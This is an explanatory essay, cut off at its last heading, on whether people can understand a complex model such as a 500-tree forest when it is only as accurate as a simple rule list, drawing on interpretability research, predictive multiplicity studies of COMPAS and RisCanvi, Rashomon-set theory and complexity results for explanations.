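# Can people understand a complex model's decisions when it is only as accurate as a simple one?

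## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A predictive model is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns an output, such as "will repay" or "will default". Computers usually derive these rules from past cases. Banks, hospitals and courts use them to help make decisions about people. The models range from a few lines of text to neural networks too large for anyone to read through. Interpretable machine learning, also known as explainable AI, studies how people can come to understand such models. Much of its literature concerns a supposed trade-off in which more accurate models are harder to understand. The question here is whether people can understand a complex model's decisions when it is right only as often as a simple one.

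An invented bank makes the case concrete. It holds records of 1,000 past loans and knows which borrowers repaid. An analyst builds two models from older records and tries both on these 1,000. One is a list of three rules:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant's debts exceed half a year's income, predict default.
3. Otherwise, predict repayment.

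The other model is a forest of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an output. Each tree produces an output for the applicant, and the forest's output is the one that most trees produce. Suppose every applicant passes through ten tests in each tree. The rule list and the forest are each right on 850 of the 1,000 loans.

A loan officer with the rule list can say what the model will predict for any applicant and which rule produces that prediction. With the forest, she can know its accuracy score, look up its output for an applicant, and run it again with a different income. If the bank lets her, she can also print all 500 trees. Whether any of this amounts to understanding the forest's decisions depends on what "understanding" means, and the literature uses the word in several ways.

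### Accuracy, size and visibility

Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model's output matches the true answer. Both of the bank's models have an accuracy of 85%, so their error rate, which is one minus accuracy, is 15%. A simple model is small enough for a person to read in full and work through by hand, such as a short rule list, a shallow tree, or a score that adds up a few points. A complex model is too large to work through by hand.

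"Black box" is a looser term. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, apply it to systems that hide their internal logic from the user. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies it both to models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and to models that are trade secrets. Her example of the second kind is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. From its documentation, she thinks people could interpret COMPAS if its owner published it.

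The bank's forest has the opposite problem, since the officer may see all of it and still be unable to follow it. A model is transparent if the user can see its inner rule, whether or not she can follow it. The printed forest is therefore transparent, but its size still makes it a black box. Using the terms this way avoids confusing whether people can see a model with whether they understand it.

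### One decision or the whole model

Guidotti and colleagues speak of global interpretability when a person can follow a model's whole logic to every possible outcome, and of local interpretability when only the reasons for a specific decision are within reach. The gap between the two can be wide. Rudin describes a loan model made of alternatives: deny the loan if the applicant has a short credit history and a bad past trade, or has at least four bad past trades, or has a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades, and so on, perhaps for hundreds of clauses. Nobody would want to read such a model whole. Yet a rejected applicant needs to see only the one clause that applied to her, and that clause is a complete reason for the denial. (Approvals are harder, because every clause must fail. Rudin sets them aside on the assumption that a bank has to justify only its refusals.)

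The forest has no such shortcut. It predicts default only if at least 251 trees do, and each tree uses its own path of ten tests, so a full account of one denial includes more than 2,500 tests. Even when two models are both too long to read, a single decision can be much easier to understand in one than in the other.

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 survey for practitioners, holds that a person who can interpret a model globally can also explain a single prediction, while understanding the whole model from single predictions requires building up from many local explanations. For computers, at least, it is less settled that a single decision is easier to explain than the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares how hard it is to compute each kind of explanation, and it covers situations in which the single decision is harder.

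### What a model does and how it does it

A second distinction separates a model's behaviour from its workings. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, borrows a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr and applies it to a loan-risk system much like the invented one. The *what* question is which risk value the system produces for each combination of income, date of birth and address. The *why* question is what those values correspond to in the world, for instance whether a high score corresponds to a low income. The *how* and *where* questions concern the system's inner steps and the parts that carry them out.

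Different people need to know different things about a system. In Zednik's example, a bank teller has to know the format in which to enter a date of birth, while the back-office employee who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A regulator needs to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk, and an engineer who wants to change the system needs to know its internal variables. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik concludes that a system is always opaque to a particular person rather than in itself. So we can't answer whether people can understand the forest without specifying which people and what they have to do with it.

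After years of use, the officer could become good at guessing the forest's outputs while knowing nothing about how it produces them. Even perfect knowledge of the outputs would not show how the forest works, because two models may behave identically and rely on radically different internal mechanisms, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

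### Lipton's test of simulatability

The most demanding standard in common use comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He calls a model simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. More concretely, the person should be able to take the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. (Lipton treats this as the strictest form of "transparency", a word he uses for understanding a mechanism and not just for seeing it.)

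He notes that there may be two standards, one for the size of a model and one for the work needed to make a prediction, because the two can grow at different rates. A full tree with twenty levels of tests contains 1,048,575 tests, but any one applicant passes through only twenty, so the officer could trace a single decision in a few minutes without reading the whole tree. The bank's forest fails both standards, because one prediction takes 5,000 tests and 500 full trees of ten levels contain more than half a million.

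A model's family therefore tells us very little about whether people can understand it. Lipton argues that a high-dimensional linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network, although many researchers class the first three types as interpretable and neural networks as not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which is easy with five inputs. With 10,000 inputs, at ten seconds a multiplication, one prediction would take a person about 28 hours. The forest's 5,000 tests would take about 14 hours at the same pace. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks human limits are tight enough to restrict how much people can disagree about it.

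Even a small model can fail a separate standard that Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to make intuitive sense on its own. He observes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A reader who takes that weight at face value may therefore learn something false, even if they can work through the whole model correctly by hand.

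Simulatability describes what a person should be able to do with a model, but Lipton reports no test of whether people can do it. The definition of a simple model depends on simulatability, so it has the same gap. People can surely simulate three rules but not 500 trees, and experiments are needed to find the limit between them.

### The dispute over accuracy and simplicity

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the best-known statement that gaining accuracy means losing simplicity. Breiman, a statistician who helped invent both single decision trees and forests, compared the two methods on ten data sets, and forests had the lower error rate on all ten. The gain varied widely, with error falling from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability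 and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better, and advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why.

In a reply published with Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company, reported that a points score built on 27 borrower characteristics had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman considered the company's method an exception.

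Rudin has argued since 2018 that complex models tend to be only about as accurate as simple ones. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and says that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that uses age, sex and number of past offences to predict rearrest in a Florida county. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

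Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, later narrowed the claim to noisy problems, where the same facts can lead to different outcomes, as in lending. She reasons that when data allow many good models, at least one of them will usually be simple. Very large neural networks dominate image and language tasks, which lack this noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. She also suspects that she and Breiman meant different things by "simple". Breiman seems to have had in mind linear models and trees grown by a 1984 procedure that does not search for the best tree. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple.

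Researchers still dispute whether interpretable models perform worse than black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a small but real loss in performance with an interpretable model. Its black box scored 0.917 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An additive model, which sums one curve per input, scored 0.900.

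Neither side, though, was investigating whether people understand the complex model. Breiman measured error rates, but his grades for interpretability are his own opinion. The closest he came to a test was showing a large tree about court delays to a roomful of Colorado judges and overhearing one say that it confirmed a suspicion about a slow district. He did not test whether people understand forests, and remarked only that tracing the votes of 100 trees would be a Herculean task. Rudin defines an interpretable model by constraints on its form, and supports the preference for short models by citing psychological research on how few items people can keep in mind at once. Her three rules give a court a reason to replace COMPAS, but they don't help a judge who still has a COMPAS score understand the reasons for it.

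This habit is common in the field. Guidotti and colleagues found that some of the work they surveyed used a model's size to stand in for how hard it is to understand, and that none of the surveyed work offered real experiments on how long people take to understand a model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) accepts such stand-ins mainly where experiments with people have already validated them. This condition is sensible, and an argument about error rates cannot satisfy it.

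### Two readings of the question

The question about the tied models can mean two things. The first is whether people can understand the complex model by any means, such as reading it, using it for a long time, or studying explanations that a separate method produces. The tie is then a useful background condition, because if people understand the rule list better than the forest, the reason cannot be that the rule list is right more often. Only tests of people can answer this version, for instance by asking them to predict a model's output on new cases. This version matters even if a bank with an equally accurate rule list should simply use the rule list, which Rudin suggests the law could require for some high-stakes decisions. She also reports that the evidence on COMPAS had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary models, and people affected by a complex model have reason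 to ask what they can know about it.

The question may also be about whether equal accuracy itself helps people understand the complex model. The officer understands the rule list completely, and she now learns that the forest got the same number of loans right. She might infer that the two models have picked up the same pattern, and that the three rules are therefore a fair guide to what the forest will do with the next applicant. That inference depends first on whether both models got the same 850 loans right, so we can start examining it without an experiment.

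## What equal accuracy does and does not settle about two models

An accuracy score shows only how many loans a model got right, so the officer cannot tell from it whether the rule list and the forest got the same 850 right. The score does limit how often the two models can give different outputs, and those limits can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The limits on disagreement

Call the two error rates e₁ and e₂, and call the share of cases that both models get wrong b. When there are only two possible outputs, two models that are both wrong have given the same output, and so have two models that are both right. They therefore disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. One model is wrong alone on e₁ − b of the cases and the other on e₂ − b, which gives:

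disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

The accuracy scores fix e₁ and e₂ but not b. Shared errors cannot outnumber the errors of the better model, and if they reach that number, disagreement falls to its minimum, |e₁ − e₂|. If the models share no errors at all, disagreement reaches its maximum, e₁ + e₂. (This assumes that the error rates sum to at most one. Above that, the models have to share some errors.)

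The bank's rule list and forest each have a 15% error rate, so they may disagree on anywhere from 0 to 300 of the 1,000 loans. If their errors are statistically independent, both are wrong on 15% of 15%, or 2.25%, of the loans, and they disagree on about 255. Because they are equally accurate, each model is right on half of the loans they disagree about. When the rule list predicts repayment and the forest predicts default, their equal accuracy gives the officer no reason to side with either.

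Two accurate models will often agree by chance, which makes raw agreement hard to judge. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) corrects for this with a measure called error consistency. It takes the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected if their errors were independent, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. Chance agreement for the bank's models is 74.5%. If they agree on 90% of loans, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that a gap in accuracy limits how high this measure can go, so it is easiest to interpret when the models are equally accurate.

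Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and to sixteen image-recognition networks. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks' errors overlapped with people's barely more than they would by chance. The networks' errors overlapped with one another's even more than different people's errors did. They infer that people and networks probably recognise objects in very different ways. Matching errors would not prove that two systems work the same way, since identical outputs can come from different steps, as with the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort.

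### When the rule list can stand in for the forest

A surrogate is a simple model used in place of a complex one to explain it, and its fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. From the accuracy scores alone, the officer can count on a fidelity of only 1 − (e₁ + e₂), or 70%, which is lower than she would expect if the two models' errors were independent. Equal accuracy guarantees a fidelity of 95% only if each model is right on at least 97.5% of cases.

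Below that level the bank has to measure agreement directly. This is easy, because the bank can run both models on a batch of new applications and compare the outputs without waiting to see who repays. A rule list can also be a good surrogate without being as accurate as the forest. One that got only 830 loans right could still match the forest on as many as 980, which would make it a better surrogate than most rule lists that equal the forest's accuracy.

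High overall fidelity can still mislead. Suppose the two models agree on 950 of 1,000 loans, and the forest predicts default on only 100. All 50 loans on which they disagree could be among those 100, and the rule list would fail to match half of the forest's refusals. The officer needs to know how often the models agree on the kind of case she has to explain.

If the bank compared the models on real applicants, she knows only how well the rules predict the forest's outputs for people like them. She can't tell from this whether the forest relies on missed payments at all, or whether it would change its output if an applicant's debts were lower, since the altered applicant may not resemble anyone in the comparison. So a simple model may serve as a surrogate for a complex one only to predict its outputs, and only when someone has measured high agreement on the relevant cases.

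### How much equally good models disagree in practice

Predictive multiplicity occurs when about equally accurate models give different outputs for the same person. It is common where outcomes are noisy, because many models tend to perform well on such data. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured it on eight data sets about American defendants and prisoners. One contains the COMPAS records of 5,380 people, with 18 yes-or-no facts about each, such as age band and number of prior offences. The best linear model for predicting rearrest had an error rate of 32.7%. Marx and colleagues treated all linear models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher as competitors. These models form a Rashomon set with a margin of 1%.

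They then asked two things about these competitors:

- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if a court swapped the best model for a single competitor. It was 17%.
- **Ambiguity** is the share of people whose prediction at least one competitor would reverse. Different competitors can do this for different people, so ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy. It was 44%.

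Across the eight data sets, ambiguity at the same margin ranged from 4% to 53%. It can also differ between groups. For predictions of violent rearrest, it was 72.9% among African-Americans and 37.2% among white people.

To compute ambiguity, the researchers had a program take each person and search for the most accurate linear model that reversed that person's prediction. They counted the people for whom that model's error stayed within the margin. The best model predicted that one person would be rearrested, but the search found a model that predicted the opposite and had exactly the same error rate as the best model, both on the training data and on new cases.

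Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error plus the margin. This is the limit e₁ + e₂ again, for a competitor whose error exceeds the best model's by the full margin. On the COMPAS data the limit is 66.4%, and the disagreement they found was about a quarter of that. A small example of theirs reaches the limit. Four linear models are each wrong on a different 25 of 100 cases, so any two of them disagree on 50 cases and all four agree on none.

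All of these models are of the same simple type, so choosing a simple model does not avoid multiplicity. However, the study did not compare a simple model with a complex one, and its figures are worst cases because the program searched for disagreement. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 linear models by varying the settings of a standard method, discrepancy was 7% and ambiguity 10%. They conclude that a casual search can detect multiplicity but cannot rule it out. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), however, reports that a small set of models gave nearly the same ambiguity as about two million trees, provided that the small set reflected variation in the data as well as in the models' parameters.

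Two models can agree on every yes-or-no decision and still give risk estimates that differ enough to matter to a lender. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, construct two models that perform almost equally well and give the same yes-or-no output on every example, yet one estimates the risk for a particular example at 9.3% and the other at 40%. They found similar gaps in real data. For 35.3% of the cases in a breast-cancer data set, at least one competing model within a 1% performance margin changed the risk estimate by at least 20 percentage points. If the bank sets interest rates by estimated risk, the officer would need a surrogate that matches the forest's probabilities as well as its decisions.

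Multiplicity also weakens the reasons a lender can give for a decision. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) recalls the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this problem, in which an applicant may have grounds to question a rejection if an equally accurate model would have approved her. An accurate account of how the lender's model reached its output does not address her complaint, which is about the choice of model.

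### The Catalan prison tool

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much milder disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk of a return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. They labelled more than 17,500 releases by what happened afterwards and used them to train points scores with whole-number weights. Their search produced 78 scores within a 1% margin of the best ones it found.

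For people released in 2019, two scores drawn at random from the pool of 78 gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people.

To judge the 91%, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest average agreement that a pool of models can have. Let K be the number of models, let μ be the average number of them that get a person wrong, and let δ be the fractional part of μ. Then:

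average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

The formula comes from counting pairs of models that disagree. If r of the K models get a person wrong, the other K − r get that person right, so r(K − r) pairs disagree about that person. For a given total number of errors, the average of r(K − r) over people is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible among them. The square bracket in the numerator is that maximum average, and the denominator is the total number of pairs.

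With two models there is one pair, and μ is e₁ + e₂. If this sum is below one, δ equals μ, and the bracket becomes μ(2 − μ) − μ(1 − μ), which equals μ. The lowest possible agreement is therefore 1 − (e₁ + e₂), or one minus twice the average error. For the bank, this is 70%, as before.

The minimum agreement rises with more models, because at least two of any three yes-or-no outputs must match. It is 54% for 78 models that are each wrong on 35% of cases, which is about the error rate of Singh and Castillo's points scores on the 2019 releases. The observed agreement of 91% is far above that.

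Each points score has a cut-off, and the disagreements were also concentrated among people whose totals were close to it. The models gave almost perfectly consistent predictions for people far from it. Watson-Daniels and colleagues saw the same tendency in synthetic data, where conflicts were most common for unusual cases near the boundary between the two outputs. If the pattern holds for the bank, the officer can rely on a surrogate for clear cases but not for close ones.

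The weights, however, varied widely across the 78 scores. Two scores could make the same prediction about a prisoner but give quite different weight to, say, his education or his lack of family support. Anyone could read every one of these models, but their high agreement on predictions did not mean that they weighed the factors in the same way.

Singh and Castillo offer two reasons why they found less multiplicity than earlier work. Their models' errors largely overlapped, so by the arithmetic above the models had to disagree less. They also restricted which models could enter the pool. An adverse fact could never lower a person's score, and error rates had to be similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Marx and colleagues required only a low error rate. Singh and Castillo say these restrictions may have contributed, but they did not test the effect separately.

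The two teams also measured different things, which explains part of the contrast. The 91% is an average over pairs of models that a solver happened to find, whereas the 17% and 44% are worst cases over every linear model within the margin. In the Catalan data, the closest counterpart to ambiguity is the share of people on whom the 78 scores disagreed, which is roughly 30% and not so far from 44%. Singh and Castillo leave open whether some score outside their pool could reverse a particular person's prediction.

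They also compared the points scores with CatBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees and that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi. They report balanced accuracy because most released people do not return to prison. This measure is the average of a model's accuracy among those who returned and its accuracy among those who did not. The last row of the table shows a policy they propose, which gives each person the lowest risk that any score in the pool assigns them.

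| Tool, tested on 2019 releases | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-returners wrongly flagged | Returners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| RisCanvi as now used | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Lowest risk in the pool | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

A points score that a person can add up by hand is almost exactly as accurate as the boosted trees, and Singh and Castillo take this as an argument against adopting the trees. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the score explains the trees, though. If we apply the limits on disagreement separately to people who returned and people who did not, the two models must disagree on at least 4% of people and could disagree on up to 72%.

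The table also shows that RisCanvi and the lowest-risk policy have almost the same accuracy, 71.5% and 71.2%. Yet RisCanvi misses most of the people who return, while the policy catches most of them but flags many more people who do not return. By the same calculation, the two must disagree on at least 31% of people. Anyone who matches two models on accuracy should therefore check that the mix of errors matches too.

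### Equally good models with different explanations

Anyone who reads the Catalan scores can see their varying weights. With complex models, people usually depend on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) tested whether equally good models yield the same explanation. The models' task was to identify, from a description of a traffic scene, the object that caused an automated car to steer, slow down or stop.

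The researchers trained 100 boosted-tree models, all within about 2% of one another in performance. They also trained 116 graph neural networks, which take in the whole scene as a web of related objects, and kept the 32 that performed within 5% of the best. For each scene, they ranked every model's inputs by importance using feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a decision. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

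The average was 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. On scenes where the models identified the right object, the averages rose to 0.40 and 0.14, which are still low. The models agreed more on which few inputs mattered most than on the full ranking. An officer who wants only the main reason for a decision would therefore get a more reliable explanation than one who reads a long list of reasons.

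Spieker and colleagues suggest two causes for the models' differing reasons. A scene may contain several equally good clues, such as a person on a crossing and a ball rolling into the road, and different models may rely on different ones. A network may also be so large that it can compute the same outputs in many ways. They could not tell from their data whether the differing reasons were all sound or whether some models had learned accidental patterns.

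The gap between 0.32 and 0.07 can't be attributed solely to the difference between trees and networks, because the trees judged objects two at a time while the networks saw the whole scene, and the study covered only one design of each. Spieker and colleagues call the boosted trees interpretable, but concede that trees large enough to perform well may need the same explanation tools as a black box. Some of the disagreement may also come from the attribution method rather than the models, a possibility they leave to future work. The practical lesson for the bank is only that it can't assume last year's explanations still apply after it retrains its forest, even if the accuracy stays at 85%.

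### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Suppose the rule list and the forest agreed on all 1,000 loans. The officer might still want to know whether the forest, like the first rule, predicts default for every possible applicant who missed two or more payments. No sample of loans can settle that, so she would need to examine the forest itself. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives some idea of how hard this is.

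*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of facts about the case that fixes the model's output whatever the other facts are. If the officer's rule holds for the forest, "missed two or more payments" is a sufficient reason for each default the forest predicts for such applicants. A decisive change is a set of facts whose reversal would flip the output. Smaller reasons and changes are more informative, so the researchers ask how hard it is to find the smallest.

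Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extend the analysis to forests and other combinations of models. Taken together, the results are as follows:

| Task | Linear model | Single tree | Neural network | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest decisive change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
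| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. No method can solve every case of the NP-complete and coNP-complete tasks in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. Σ₂ᵖ-complete tasks are probably harder, because even checking a proposed answer is hard.

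The easy entries have simple methods. For a linear model, a program can find the smallest decisive change by ranking the facts by how strongly each pushes towards the present output, then reversing them from the top until the output flips. For a tree, it can check every end point with the opposite output and count how many of the applicant's facts would have to change to reach it. There is probably no fast method that works for neural networks in general. Barceló and colleagues show that networks can reproduce any logical circuit, so such a method would also solve problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. They also show, for one restricted class of networks and under a further unproven assumption, that a network with 36 layers is harder to explain in this sense than one with 6.

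Simple models are not easier to explain on every task. The tests along an applicant's path through a decision tree are a sufficient reason for the decision, and anyone can read them off. But some of those tests may be unnecessary, and finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a single tree. Later work has found more tasks where simple models are easier to explain and more where they are not. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) shows that statements such as "you would have been refused even if your income had been higher" are easier to compute for linear models and a generalised form of decision tree than for neural networks. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that identifying changes that would alter a single decision is tractable for trees but not for rule lists, which many people consider just as readable.

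In a forest, the difficulty comes from the vote. Bassan and colleagues prove that the tasks stay hard even if every tree is tiny, so trimming the bank's trees would not solve the problem. Using fewer trees does help. If each tree has m end points and there are k trees, several of the tasks take time that grows roughly as m to the power k. A full tree of ten levels has 1,024 end points, so three trees have about a billion combinations, which a computer can handle. For the bank's 500 trees, the number of combinations has more than 1,500 digits. By contrast, combining just two linear models already makes the tasks intractable.

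These proofs concern a model's form, not its accuracy, so matching the rule list's accuracy does not make the forest easier to explain. In its review of this work, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that models typically become harder to explain as they get more complex or less linear.

The hardness results also concern the worst case, which limits what we can conclude from them about any particular model. If a task is NP-complete for forests, probably no fast method works for all of them, but one may still work for the bank's forest. Other researchers translate forests into logical formulas and use general-purpose solvers to search for explanations, which is sensible if many forests are easier than the worst case.

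The link to human understanding is even weaker. Barceló and colleagues say that their notion of interpretability is not meant to be definitive and that most definitions refer to people. How hard a model family is for a computer does not always match how hard it is for a person. The bank's rule list belongs to a family that is hard in the worst case, but it uses only two yes-or-no facts, so the officer can check all four kinds of applicant in her head. A linear model with 10,000 inputs is easy for a computer on every task in the table but far too long for a person to work through by hand. Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones, which is good advice if a program analyzes the trees but could be poor advice if a person has to read them.

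An explanation that can be computed quickly is not necessarily useful either. The smallest sufficient reason for a refusal might list thirty facts, and reading it might not help the officer predict the forest's next output. She might also predict that output well from a rough rule that is usually right but would not count as an exact explanation. Complexity results apply to exact explanations, which people may not need.

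## When a simple model can match a complex one

The rule list and the forest in the bank example are equally accurate by assumption. In practice, an analyst has to find a simple model that is as accurate as the complex one, and such a model may not exist. Theorists have worked out conditions under which one does, and benchmark studies give some idea of how often researchers find it.

### From many good models to a simple one

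Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, set out the argument behind Rudin's claim that data which allow many good models usually allow a simple one. They start with a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and a set of training cases. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose training error is within a chosen margin θ of the lowest:

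training error of the model ≤ lowest training error in the class + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to this set. If a class has 100,000 models and 1,000 of them are within the margin, the ratio is 1%. For infinite classes, the ratio is calculated using a measure of volume instead of a count.

An analyst might want to search only a small class of models and still find one that does about as well as the best model in a larger class containing it. For example, the larger class might hold all linear models, and the smaller only points scores, which are linear models with a few whole-number weights.

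The first theorem assumes that at least one points score has an error within γ of the best linear model's error, L*, where both errors are for the whole population and not just the training data. With n training cases, and with probability at least 1 − ε, the best points score then has a training error of at most:

L* + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

The last term allows for chance in which cases were used for training. With 10,000 past loans and ε at 1%, this term is 1.5 percentage points. The theorem assumes much of what the analyst wants to know, and she cannot check the assumption because nobody can observe errors on the whole population.

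To show when the assumption is likely to hold, the researchers imagine the smaller class as a random sample of the larger. If 1% of the models in the larger class are good, the chance that 526 randomly chosen models are all bad is 0.99 to the power 526, or about 0.5%. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs about 5,156 models to make that chance equally low. A higher Rashomon ratio therefore makes a good simple model more likely. But real simple classes are not random samples, and the researchers call the example artificial.

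A later theorem replaces random sampling with two other assumptions. The first is that for every good complex model, some model in the simple class has outputs that differ from it by at most some distance δ. The second is that the loss, meaning the penalty for wrong outputs, is smooth, so a small change in a model's outputs changes its loss only a little.

The proof can be pictured by treating each model as a point, with similar outputs placing models close together. Smoothness means that models close to a very good model are also good, so the Rashomon set can contain a ball of models with radius δ. There is a simple model within δ of the ball's centre, so it lies inside the ball and is also good. If the set has room for ten balls that do not overlap, it contains at least ten different simple models, and a larger set has room for more.

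This result depends largely on the approximation assumption. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, so does the best one, and smoothness alone then guarantees that this simple model is nearly as good. A large Rashomon set adds more simple models, and it may contain wider balls, in which case a cruder approximation is enough.

Good approximations can also be very large. The researchers cite a result for models that divide the input space into N fixed regions and give one output for each. With d inputs, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes four times as many regions with two inputs and 1,024 times as many with ten. In these theorems, "simple" refers to a mathematical property of the class of models, such as how few it contains, so a person may not be able to read the simple model that a theorem shows to exist.

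Plain accuracy is not smooth either, because the output flips if a borrower's estimated risk moves from 49.9% to 50.1%. The theorem therefore suits measures that score the risk estimates themselves, and does not directly guarantee equal accuracy.

Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify. They suggest comparing several standard methods on the same data. If the methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a simple model is worth looking for. They also gradually increased the complexity of trees and polynomial models on 52 data sets. On all 52, the lowest training error fell at first, while the Rashomon ratio grew or stayed about the same. After that, added complexity barely reduced the training error, and the ratio began to shrink.

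### How noise favours simple models

The theorems leave open why so many models should be good in the first place. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace this to noise in the outcomes. A borrower may default because of an illness that nothing in his application could have predicted. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose chance reverses 10% of the bank's outcomes. A model that was wrong on 15% of loans is now wrong on 22%, and the variance of its errors, e(1 − e), rises from 0.128 to 0.172.
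2. Higher variance widens the possible gap between a model's error on training data and its error on new cases. The main term in their bound grows with the square root of the variance, so by about 16% in this example.
3. An analyst who tests models on held-out cases notices the gap and moves to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, the standard testing procedure chose shallower trees.
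4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio. As a class grows more complex, bad models multiply faster than good ones.

They proved the fourth step for decision trees under assumptions they consider typical, and checked it on 19 data sets. They used trees of one to seven levels on 14 data sets and linear models with one to four inputs on 6, so at least one data set was used for both. The ratio fell as complexity rose.

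However, the ratio compares each model only with the best of its own class. If the best two-level tree were wrong on 40% of cases, a large share of two-level trees might be nearly as good, but none would be very useful. The evidence that simple models match complex ones therefore comes from the third step, where the analyst has already seen the simpler class do at least as well on held-out cases. The penalty in the second step also shrinks as the amount of data grows. With a hundred times as many loans, its main term would be a tenth as large, and the bank would have less reason to avoid a complex model.

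In a separate test on 12 data sets, the researchers reversed up to 25% of the outcomes and counted all the good four-level trees. On average, the number of good trees rose with noise, and their predictions tended to differ more. Noise therefore favours both ties in accuracy and disagreement between the tied models. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like this one.

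Rudin relies on this work when she limits her claim to noisy problems. Her own example is a project in New York, where her team began trying to predict manhole fires and explosions in 2007. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The power engineers could also comment on the linear model, which helped the team correct the data.

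Recidivism is noisy in the same way, since whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he finds a job. Images and language lack this noise, and a short rule about a few pixels cannot come close to the accuracy of a complex network. Breiman's results fit this pattern, since forests improved on single trees far more in recognising letters than in predicting diabetes. Predictable labels alone do not rule out a simple model, since a three-line rule can identify leap years without error. Simple models fall behind when the labels are predictable and the pattern behind them is complicated.

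### Benchmark results on tables of data

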